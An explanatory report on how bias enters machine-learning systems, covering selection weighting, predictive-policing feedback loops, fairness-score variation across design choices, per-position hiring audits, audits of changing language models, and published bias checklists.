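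| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same fact means different things | A gap in employment means one thing for new parents and another for other applicants |
| Learning bias | A modelling choice widens differences in performance | A smaller, cheaper model loses patterns that only a few applicants share |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the measure of success doesn't suit the people the model will judge | The team tests the model only on applicants from one city |
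| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not designed to do | Managers use interview scores to set starting pay |

The categories overlap. For example, label-choice bias is a form of measurement bias. Historical, representation and measurement bias are already in the data when the team begins training. The other four come from how the team builds and tests the model, or from how people use it.

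### Accurate records of an unequal world

Historical bias can remain even when data are collected perfectly. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America. An image search for "CEO" that matched this figure would show almost only men. Suresh and Guttag argue that an accurate figure isn't enough to decide what the search should show, and that the people affected should help weigh the harm. Google has since changed its results to include more women.

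The same thing happens with text. Many language programs rely on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to how people use them. Suresh and Guttag cite research by Garg and colleagues (2018), who found that embeddings reproduce the stereotypes of the decade their text comes from. "Nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men, and a translation or speech-recognition program built on the embeddings can reproduce these associations in its output. Morewedge and colleagues believe large language models such as ChatGPT have a related problem because these models also learn from biased human behaviour, but the researchers mention this only in passing and don't measure the effect.

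More text from the same decade would contain the same stereotypes. A team can instead deliberately make its data differ from reality, for example by including more passages about female engineers than a random sample would contain. Suresh and Guttag consider this a possible remedy for historical bias. The team must then decide what the data should look like, which it cannot learn from any dataset.

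### People missing from the records

ImageNet illustrates representation bias. Researchers use this collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs to train image-recognition systems, but about 45% of the pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a model trained on ImageNet was much worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan or India.

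Even a random sample can represent a small group badly. If 5% of the adults aged 18 to 40 in a medical dataset are pregnant, the model has few examples of pregnancy to learn from, although that share matches the population. Selection bias, by contrast, occurs when the cases in the data differ systematically from those the model will be used on. For instance, a model of an infectious disease may learn only from patients whose doctors thought they were ill enough to test.

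An earlier decision often determines whose outcomes are recorded. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report from the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency, gives lending and hiring as examples. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lent to them, and an employer sees only the work of the people it hired.

Suppose the call-centre company has had 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group are graduates. If the company had hired everybody, 40% of the graduates and 80% of the non-graduates would have earned a good rating, since many graduates find the work dull. So 60% of each group is suited to the job. The recruiters hired half of group A's graduates and half of its non-graduates, and 60% of those employees earned a good rating. They hired half of group B's graduates but only one in ten of its non-graduates.

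| Group B | Applicants | Suited | Chance of being hired | Hired | Good ratings on file | Weight | Weighted good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 500 | 200 | 1/2 | 250 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Non-graduates | 500 | 400 | 1/10 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | | 300 | 140 (47%) | | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

Every rating in the files is correct, yet group B appears much less suited than group A. A crude model that used only each applicant's group would score group A at 0.60 and group B at 0.47. With a threshold of 0.6, it would invite everyone from group A and no one from group B.

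The last two columns show the correction. Each hired non-graduate had a one-in-ten chance of being hired, so the company counts that person ten times, to stand for nine similar applicants whom it rejected. Each hired graduate counts twice. In general, let *Yᵢ* be person *i*'s outcome, let *Rᵢ* be 1 if the company recorded it and 0 if not, and let *πᵢ* be the chance that it would be recorded. The estimated average for all *N* people is

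$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

*Rᵢ* is 1 with probability *πᵢ*, so the ratio *Rᵢ*/*πᵢ* averages 1 and each person contributes *Yᵢ* on average. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper about surveys.

Weighting would be unnecessary if the model had a feature for graduate status, because it would then compare graduates with graduates and find the two groups equally suited. But neither the feature nor the weights would help if the recruiters had chosen people for reasons that nobody wrote down. If they had hired the non-graduates who impressed them at interview, and 45 of the 50 had earned good ratings instead of 40, the weighted estimate for group B would be 65%, which is too high.

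Weighting cannot correct for people who had no chance of being recorded. If the recruiters had hired no non-graduates from group B, there would be no records of them to weight. The company would know that about 200 of the group's 500 graduates were suited, but the number of suited non-graduates could be anything from 0 to 500. The suited share of the group could then be anywhere from 20% to 70%, and no calculation on the existing files could narrow that range. The company would have to assume that group B's non-graduates resemble group A's, or hire a few at random and see how many are suited. Weighting is nearly as unreliable when the chance of being recorded is tiny. If the recruiters had hired two of the 500 non-graduates, each would count 250 times, and one manager's opinion of one employee would move the estimate for the group by 25 percentage points.

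### When people supply the labels

The example assumed honest ratings, but in practice the target variable is often a person's judgement, which the model learns to imitate. Morewedge and colleagues describe how Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its own past hiring decisions. The algorithm revealed a gender bias that people had not noticed when they looked at the decisions one at a time.

The features an algorithm uses can also create bias. COMPAS, the court risk-scoring tool, used defendants' earlier arrests and the arrests of their friends and relatives, which depend partly on where police patrol. Suresh and Guttag give this as one reason for the tool's higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

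How much prejudice a label contains depends partly on how carefully people made the choice it records. Psychologists have found that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than careful ones. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) therefore predicted that an algorithm would learn more bias from quick than from deliberate behaviour, and tested this in two online experiments.

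Participants chose four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger. Agan and colleagues assigned the strangers' names at random, using names that signal race and gender, so the films could not explain any preference participants showed for recommenders like themselves. Some participants had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the deliberate ones, and had both rank the films for one set of participants whose choices were in neither algorithm's training data.

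| Advantage of recommendations from the participant's own group | Deliberate | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (981 people): chance that a participant chose the film | +1.4 points | +3.1 points |
| Experiment 1: place in the algorithm's ranking | about 1 higher | 2.7 higher |
| Experiment 2 (753 white men): chance that a participant chose the film | +0.8 points | +0.5 points |
| Experiment 2: place in the algorithm's ranking | 1.9 higher | 3.3 higher |

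The first experiment fits the prediction well. In the second, neither group of participants showed a statistically significant preference, and the rushed participants' preference was, if anything, smaller. Yet both algorithms favoured the participants' own group, and the one trained on rushed choices did so more. Agan and colleagues explain that a single choice depends on many things an algorithm can't observe, and that averaging over similar choices removes much of this variation, which makes a small preference easier to detect. Ranking can then turn a slight difference in predicted choices into several places on a list. But an algorithm can also turn a chance pattern in its training data into a consistent ranking, so the second experiment supports the theory less strongly. It still suggests that finding no significant bias in human choices doesn't show that a ranking system trained on them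 is unbiased.

The Facebook audit that Morewedge and colleagues cite comes from the same study. Interviewers watched over a shared screen while 662 American users rated how much they wanted to see the posts near the top of their News Feed. When users wanted two posts equally, the one from a friend of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. People You May Know, which suggests new friends, showed no detectable gap among 436 users. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India. The News Feed gap there was 1.11 places, but the estimate for friend suggestions was too imprecise to rule out a gap of up to 0.84.

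In a separate survey, users said they gave more thought to adding friends than to reacting to posts, which fits the theory. But the two features differ in other ways, and the researchers had no access to Facebook's algorithms. They also asked users how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted to add that person. The film experiments are therefore better evidence about the cause, while the audit is better evidence that the gap exists on a real platform.

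For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded recent reactions and comments. Posts from the user's own group made up 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. If Facebook trains its next algorithm on those reactions, that algorithm will learn from choices the current one helped to shape.

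### When predictions produce the next records

A feedback loop occurs when a system's predictions influence the data that people later use to update it. The most studied case is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police used to patrol district A more, so their files list 60 crimes there and 40 in district B. The police have 100 patrols a week, and half the patrols in each district find a crime. If the software divides patrols in proportion to the records, it sends 60 to A and 40 to B in the first week, and they find 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. The files now list 90 crimes in A and 60 in B. A's share is still 60%, so the software divides the next week's patrols in the same way. If the software instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, A's share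 grows from the first week.

| | Crimes on file (A and B), patrols in proportion | Share in A | Crimes on file (A and B), all patrols to the top district | Share in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| After 1 week | 90 and 60 | 60% | 110 and 40 | 73% |
| After 2 weeks | 120 and 80 | 60% | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| After 10 weeks | 360 and 240 | 60% | 560 and 40 | 93% |

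The old imbalance never corrects itself under the proportional rule, and under the other rule it grows until the files make A look like the source of nearly all crime.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the idea on police drug records from Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and found it spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. In a further simulation, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The algorithm's crime predictions for the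 targeted areas then rose increasingly above those for other areas. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's reply that it doesn't predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Oakland simulation therefore shows what the algorithm would do with drug-crime records, rather than what PredPol's customers did. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found similar arrest rates for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. That comparison doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because analysts often work from the same records and the study did not follow the effects of long-term use.

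*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the proportional rule as an urn with a red ball for every recorded crime in district A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which district the only officer visits, and the ball is returned to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, with parameters equal to the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the share will usually settle between 50% and 70%. If it starts with one of each, every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so luck in the first few days can permanently determine the pattern of patrols.

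The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, a fair division would send 52% of patrols to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead tends to 100%, because each visit to B adds slightly more to its records, which leads to more visits. The drift is very slow when the difference is this small. A rough calculation suggests that, for an urn starting with 50 balls of each colour, B would reach 90% only after more than a trillion recorded crimes. The drift is much faster when the gap is wider or the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated a system that discards old records for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime. The correct share of patrols for the busier area was 56.7%, but its share in the simulation moved towards 100%.

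Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter police records no matter where officers patrol. When reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier area a long-run share of about 60%, close to the correct figure. This assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area.

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is a version of inverse weighting. In the first week of the two-district example, A received 60% of patrols, so the police would discard 60% of the 30 crimes that patrols found there and keep 12. In B, they would discard 40% of the 20 crimes found and also keep 12. The new records would then correctly show equal crime. In simulations, PredPol's algorithm fluctuated around the correct division once the researchers filtered its data in this way. However, the method needs some patrols in both districts, because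 if every patrol goes to A, there are no discoveries from B to keep.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on when feedback loops occur. Chapman and colleagues (2022) ran PredPol's method on randomly scattered crimes. False hot spots formed when crimes found by patrols were fed back into the data, but not without that feedback. Akpinar and colleagues simulated Bogotá using only crimes that victims reported, so patrols could not affect the records. The models still predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom go to the police. Using only victims' reports can therefore remove the feedback loop but leave a selection bias.

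Semsar and colleagues also ran their own simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, with eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting rates. Conventional hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever past crimes cluster, produced feedback loops too. PredPol's method had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five of the eight settings. The researchers warn that PredPol's bias may grow faster over a longer period, although in five settings the gap changed fastest under hot-spot policing based on a single month of records. In some settings, the extra patrols went to majority-white neighbourhoods. A team therefore can't assume it knows which group a feedback loop will harm, and needs to test the system with records from its own city.

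### Would more data solve the problem?

A larger sample reduces random error, and it can fix representation bias if the new records describe the people who were missing. That is why extra pictures of women improved the smile detector in Suresh and Guttag's example.

If the data are biased, collecting more can make a team more confident in a wrong answer. In the hiring example, 60% of group B was suited to the job, but only 47% of those hired earned good ratings. With 30 ratings, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 65%, which includes the true 60%. With 3,000 ratings of people hired by the same recruiters, it would run from about 45% to 48%, and the company would wrongly rule out 60%.

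Biased labels are just as persistent. In a theoretical model by Agan and colleagues, an algorithm that has unlimited data and predicts people's choices as well as possible still learns more bias from rushed choices than from deliberate ones. They suggest asking a small sample of users what they actually want, using the answers to predict where users' behaviour differs from their preferences, and adjusting the rankings accordingly, but they haven't tested this.

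When selection causes the bias, a few records of people who were left out can be more useful than many more records of people already included. If the recruiters had never hired a non-graduate from group B, hiring 50 such applicants at random would typically let the company estimate their success rate to within about six percentage points, while another 50,000 ratings of graduates would leave that rate unknown.

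## How do modelling and testing choices create or hide bias?

A team with a sensible target variable and good records still has to decide which features the model may use, what training should optimise, which finished model to keep and how to test it. Any of these choices can disadvantage a group, and the choice of test can also make a biased model look fair.

### Deleting the protected attribute

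Deleting race or sex from the data rarely removes its influence, because other features carry much of the same information and many weak clues add up to a strong one. Suppose the company holds a series of yes-or-no facts about its applicants, each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B. If the groups are equally large and the facts are independent within each group, a guess at an applicant's group based on one fact is right 60% of the time. A guess based on the majority of 25 facts is right 85% of the time, and one based on the majority of 101 facts is right 98% of the time. If managers' ratings favour group A, a model trained on them will give weight to whatever group A's members tend to have in common, without having to guess anyone's group explicitly.

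This may have happened at a hiring vendor, discussed below, that scored applicants only on how they played online games. Its recommendations still put Black applicants at a marked disadvantage in about a tenth of positions. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study of the vendor, guessed in an interview with Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but she has no causal evidence for this.

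Deleting the attribute can also create bias. Suppose the target variable is accurate, but the typing test understates group B's skill by 10 points because its members learned on a different keyboard. A group B applicant who scores 60 should have scored 70. If equal numbers from both groups get each score, a model without the attribute will treat every 60 as a 65, which overrates group A by five points and underrates group B by five. A model with the attribute can estimate both groups' skill accurately.

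The same knowledge does harm when the target variable is biased, as adding each patient's clinic did in the health-care example. So keeping the attribute makes most sense when the team trusts the target variable but suspects that a feature means different things in different groups. Even then, American courts may treat using it in decisions as disparate treatment. Testers need the attribute even if the model doesn't use it, because they can't compare groups without it.

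### Optimising the average

Training usually minimises the average error over everyone, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to a large group and 100 to a small one, and the company is choosing between two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the large group | 95% (45 errors) | 94% (54 errors) |
| Accuracy for the small group | 70% (30 errors) | 78% (22 errors) |
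| Accuracy for everyone | 92.5% (75 errors) | 92.4% (76 errors) |

An objective of average accuracy favours model 1 because it makes one fewer error overall, although model 2 makes about a quarter fewer errors on the small group. With groups of these sizes, the small group must gain nine percentage points of accuracy to offset a one-point loss in the large group. A manager who sees only the 92.5% figure has no reason to suspect that the model is wrong about three in ten people in the small group.

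The company could instead give the two groups equal weight, which makes the averages 82.5% and 86%, or reject any model that falls below a minimum accuracy in either group. It would first need more test cases from the small group, since a difference of eight errors among 100 people could easily be due to chance. Even a model that is equally accurate for both groups could be biased, because one group's errors might all be wrongful rejections and the other's all undeserved invitations.

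### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Models 1 and 2 illustrate model multiplicity, in which many models can perform about equally well overall but differ in other ways. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In predictive multiplicity, equally accurate models make different predictions for some people. In procedural multiplicity, they work differently inside. The paper describes two credit-scoring models that gave the same result for every case in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on factors such as income and tax history. Testing their outputs on those cases would not have revealed the difference.

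A company can sometimes reduce bias without giving up accuracy, because equally accurate models can make different decisions, which is called multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that one model may select far more people from one group while an equally accurate one selects both groups at similar rates.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much results change when the same type of model is trained again. Training involves chance, for example in which records end up in the training portion, so each run produces a slightly different model. The researchers used public data on credit, employment and mortgages, and three standard types of model. For each combination, they drew 3,000 records, trained 5,000 models, and repeated this with 45 different draws. The gap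 between groups' selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. Picking the model with the smallest gap therefore usually reduced accuracy only a little. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where it might have lowered accuracy by about 5%.

Another run might always produce a better model, so a company needs to know when to stop. To limit how much gain to expect from one more model, Hays and colleagues multiply its chance of beating the best one so far by the largest possible improvement. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points and the next model has a one-in-100 chance of beating it, the expected gain is at most 0.1 points. The company stops when that gain is worth less to it than the cost of training another model. Nobody knows the true chance, so the method calculates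 an upper limit that is very likely to hold. Using this cautious limit typically meant training tens of models more than necessary. After about 60 models, the expected improvement from each further one was only hundredths of a percent.

The researchers estimate that each model cost them about $0.00004 in computing time. Commercial datasets can have millions of records, which makes retraining more expensive and probably leaves less variation to exploit. The winning model is also likely to look better than it is, because luck on the test data helps a model win. The company should therefore measure the gap again on data it has left untouched until the end.

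### One model with many fairness scores

Designers also make dozens of small decisions about preparing and testing data, often without considering alternatives. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, runs every combination of a set of plausible decisions to show how the results vary. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applied it to fairness, using models that predicted from US census data which people under 65 with low incomes had public health insurance.

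The researchers varied nine design decisions, including whether to delete race or sex, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to use and where to set the threshold. This gave 61,440 combinations. For each one, they measured the gaps between racial groups in the false positive rate and the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate), and used the larger gap as the score. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the largest possible gap.

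The scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19). How the designers split the records into training and test sets, for instance whether they kept the same racial mix in both, had the largest effect, accounting for 37.5% of the variation. The interaction between that decision and the threshold accounted for another 31.3%. Deleting race or sex was not, by itself, among the ten largest effects.

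Simson and colleagues then tested each unchanged model in 28 ways. They compared either every pair of racial groups or just the white majority with everyone else, kept or dropped some groups, and used either the full test data or a subset, such as residents of Los Angeles. For 94.51% of the models, the choice of test alone changed the score by at least 0.9. One model with typical variation scored 0.64 on the standard test and 0, the best possible score, on another.

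Merging minority groups can hide bias. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of insured people in the majority, 88% of the 500 insured people in one minority and 40% of the 100 in another. Across the two minorities, it identifies 480 of 600 people (440 plus 40), which is also 80%. Comparing the majority with everyone else therefore shows no gap, even though the rates for the two minorities differ by 48 percentage points.

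Some of the variation in the insurance study is probably noise. The standard test takes the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a few people could push a score close to 1. A team that wants a flattering number could still report a score it got by chance, and readers of the report would have trouble telling it from a real one. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) also finds that fairness results are very sensitive to how testers sample the test data.

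Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for picking the test that gives the best score. Like the search for a less discriminatory model, it involves trying many options and keeping the best, but it changes only the test and not the model, so the people being judged gain nothing. A team can guard against it by choosing the test in advance or publishing the results of all 28 tests, neither of which requires retraining. Varying the design decisions takes more work, although a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important decisions.

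The researchers advise against simply adopting the combination with the best score. They prefer to use the results to find decisions that deserve a closer look, which requires ranking the decisions correctly. The insurance study trained a second model to predict the fairness scores and ranked the decisions by their influence on its predictions. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can rank decisions wrongly when they interact. In an artificial example with three either-or decisions, switching the first or the second always changed accuracy by five points and switching the third changed it by four, but the method ranked the third highest.

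Their alternative compares only analyses that differ in a single decision. Let *f*(*c*, *b*) be the result when the team picks option *c* for decision *i* and settles all its other decisions in the way *b*. In the basic version, the importance of decision *i* is the variance across its options, averaged over the set *B* of all the ways to settle the others:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\mathrm{Var}_{c}\,f(c,b)$$

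Two results five points apart have a variance of 0.000625 (0.025²), and two results four points apart have a variance of 0.0004, so the first two decisions now rank above the third. Rewolinski and colleagues tried the method on five published analyses, none about fairness, so it is not known whether it would reorder the decisions in the insurance study.

An average can also hide a rare but severe failure. In another artificial example, one of 12 decisions made no difference except in 32 of the 4,096 combinations, where it cut accuracy by 30 points. That decision ranked last by average effect but first by worst case. A team that fears severe harm to a small group should look at both rankings.

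### A hiring tool that passed when its jobs were pooled

Pymetrics, the vendor that used online games, screened applicants for many large employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database, based on how they played the games. The model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The researchers believe employers very probably rejected most applicants marked "do not recommend", since the average position drew 2,404 applications.

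Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, above the four-fifths (80%) threshold in the US guidelines. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's rate fell below the four-fifths threshold and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions at once. Of the positions with enough data, 10.62% had adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32% on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people and 14.74% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the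 most favoured group in those positions, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

Pooling can hide such disparities by cancelling them out or diluting them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the patterns cancel out. Bana told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that this was "roughly the pattern we found". But only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so strong reversals in favour of other groups must have been uncommon. Much of the effect probably came from dilution, as the many positions with small gaps outweighed the fewer with large ones.

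If a group applies mostly for jobs that are easier to get, a figure pooled across jobs can look balanced even when that group is at a disadvantage in every job.

| | Group A: applied | Group A: recommended | Group B: applied | Group B: recommended | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 | 450 (90%) | 900 | 630 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Finance | 500 | 200 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.75 |
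| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 | 650 (65%) | 1,000 | 660 (66%) | 1.02 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths test, yet the pooled result slightly favours group B.

Dividing the real positions into broad occupations didn't help much. Among management jobs, for example, Black applicants' overall rate was 87% of the highest group's rate, but 14.7% of the individual positions had adverse impact on them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation with an overall ratio below four-fifths. The difference between overall and individual-position results matters because New York City's guidance on its mandatory hiring audits appears to let vendors combine data from several employers.

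The vendor had also aimed to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers it paid confirmed that the seven models they inspected were built to avoid adverse impact. One possible reason this failed is that the people a vendor tests a model on may differ from those who later apply for the job.

The study covers only one vendor, which uses an unusual method, and about 60% of applicants had not recorded their race. The researchers couldn't check whether the models picked good workers, so they can't say whether job requirements justified any of the disparities. Adverse impact is therefore a strong reason to investigate bias but doesn't prove it. The study also doesn't compare the tool's choices with those the same employers would have made without it, so Stanford HAI's statement that such tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence.

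In the study, 10% of the people who applied for four positions were recommended for none, more than if the decisions had been independent. Even a separate audit of every position would miss this. In the researchers' simulations of wider job searches, applicants needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

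### How long an audit stays true

Many companies now rent a large language model over the internet instead of training their own, so the provider can change the model after the company has tested it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 queries to models from five providers (Anthropic was added in the second round). Each query presented a start-up pitch and asked the model whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied, to signal gender, origin and an elite or ordinary education.

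Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. The table shows some of its results, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

| Effect on the amount invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than ordinary university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Female rather than male founder | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
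| French rather than white American name | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005). The prompts were identical, so they can't explain the change. It is less clear which effects changed. The advantage for French names seems to have vanished, but that result is based on six names, and no single change remained significant after the strictest correction. There is also no record from the first round of which model the provider used to answer, so the only evidence is the model name in the researcher's code.

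All four newer models differed from their predecessors, DeepSeek's the most. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded elite founders only seven percentage points more often than others, but gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. A year later, its new model funded elite founders 33 points more often, while the difference in amounts fell to about €9,000. Anyone who relied on the old audit and checked only the amounts would have wrongly concluded that the preference had faded.

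The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the baseline pitch, across every model and round. Facchini does not call it unfair, since education is not a protected attribute and investors may have reasons to value it. Facchini uses it to test how long a measurement stays accurate, and found that the preference kept the same direction while its size and form changed.

Providers decide when the models change. They promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but in the two cases that could be checked, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of the promised six. Providers sometimes also change the model behind a name without changing the name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its online change log, but the model's answers do not show it.

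Facchini recommends recording the model version with every answer, repeating the audit whenever the model changes rather than once a year, and auditing several models of the same kind to learn which biases they share. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers decides when to update it, so it can audit each new version before switching to it.

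## What do the existing checklists ask?

Many published checklists can help designers with these choices. Most cover similar project stages and harms, but they differ in how much work an honest answer takes. A designer can answer some questions with a single word, while others require her to describe a dataset, define a quantity, calculate a number or name a person.

### What a designer has to produce

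*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) is one of the most demanding guides, though it contains few questions. Written by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, two of whom worked on the hospital study, it tells organisations to list every algorithm they use and record each one's actual target, the variable it predicts, and its ideal target, what it should predict. Even the actual target can be hard to find. In the guide's example, a team leader describes the software as a "risk engine", and the team learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's medical costs. To find the ideal target, the team asks what decision the score informs.

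The team then compares the average ideal target between groups at the same score, as the hospital study did with illness. The Playbook treats a gap as bias. If the team finds a gap, it can retrain the model on a better target, collect better data or stop using the model.

The right measure depends on the decision. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital that sorted emergency patients partly by how many resources each was likely to use. Because a first assessment is quick, the hospital cared less about unnecessary assessments than about leaving a critically ill patient to wait. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the researchers looked for them in the records. The existing method caught critical conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients.

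Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) covers far more ground, taking product teams through six stages, from imagining a system to monitoring it after launch. At the start, a team should "consider whether the system should exist" and who will gain or lose power from it. Before building a prototype, the team decides how it will measure fairness and how large a deviation it will accept. Even if the system stays within that limit, the team tests it with users, because the chosen measures may miss some harms. At nearly every stage, a team that can't remove a potential harm should document why and consider abandoning the project. However, many items begin with "consider", so a team can complete them just by discussing them.

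Gebru and colleagues' datasheets require the people who create a dataset to write answers to questions such as "Is any information missing from individual instances?" and "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read every question before collecting any data, while it is still easy to change the plan. After trials with product teams at two technology companies, they rephrased questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and broke up a section on legal and ethical matters because teams tended to avoid those questions when they appeared together. A dataset can be biased even if its datasheet is complete and honest, since creators can't foresee every use and may not know which groups the people in their records belong to.

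Lee and Singh (2021), in *Risk Identification Questionnaire for Detecting Unintended Bias*, argue that checklists are the wrong tool for discovering problems. A pilot's checklist confirms that the crew has taken known steps, so it should be short and leave no room for interpretation. Looking for unknown risks requires open questions and time to discuss them. Their questionnaire has one section of background questions and six sections that match stages of development to Suresh and Guttag's original six sources of bias. For example, questions about data collection deal with representation bias, and those about choosing features deal with measurement bias. Their poster, *Risk identification questionnaire for unintended bias*, applies the questionnaire to a model that predicts insurance fraud. The data may be worse for claimants who speak little English, and they leave out undetected fraud. In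 their survey, 86% of practitioners agreed that the questionnaire could uncover unexpected issues, but this figure measures opinions of the tool, not how many issues it found.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published a workbook for civil servants, *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), that describes a three-step self-assessment for bias. The team reads about social, statistical and cognitive biases that can arise at each stage of a project, considers which ones might affect its own work, and records what it will do about them. The institute's online version, *Bias Self-Assessment*, defines each bias and provides discussion questions about it. The workbook also contains three broad questions that begin "How could the use of the AI system", one each for harassment, direct discrimination and indirect discrimination.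 The word "how" prompts the team to describe a route to harm instead of just answering "no".

The longest list is *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Lee and colleagues started with 382 questions from five existing frameworks and ended with 245, of which 32 concern fairness. They divide the questions into three levels of detail, for executives, managers and technical staff, so that nobody has to answer all of them. Most are yes-or-no, such as "Do you establish mechanisms that facilitate the system's auditability?" A team could truthfully answer yes without having audited anything. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the risk of box-ticking and want teams to support each answer with evidence.

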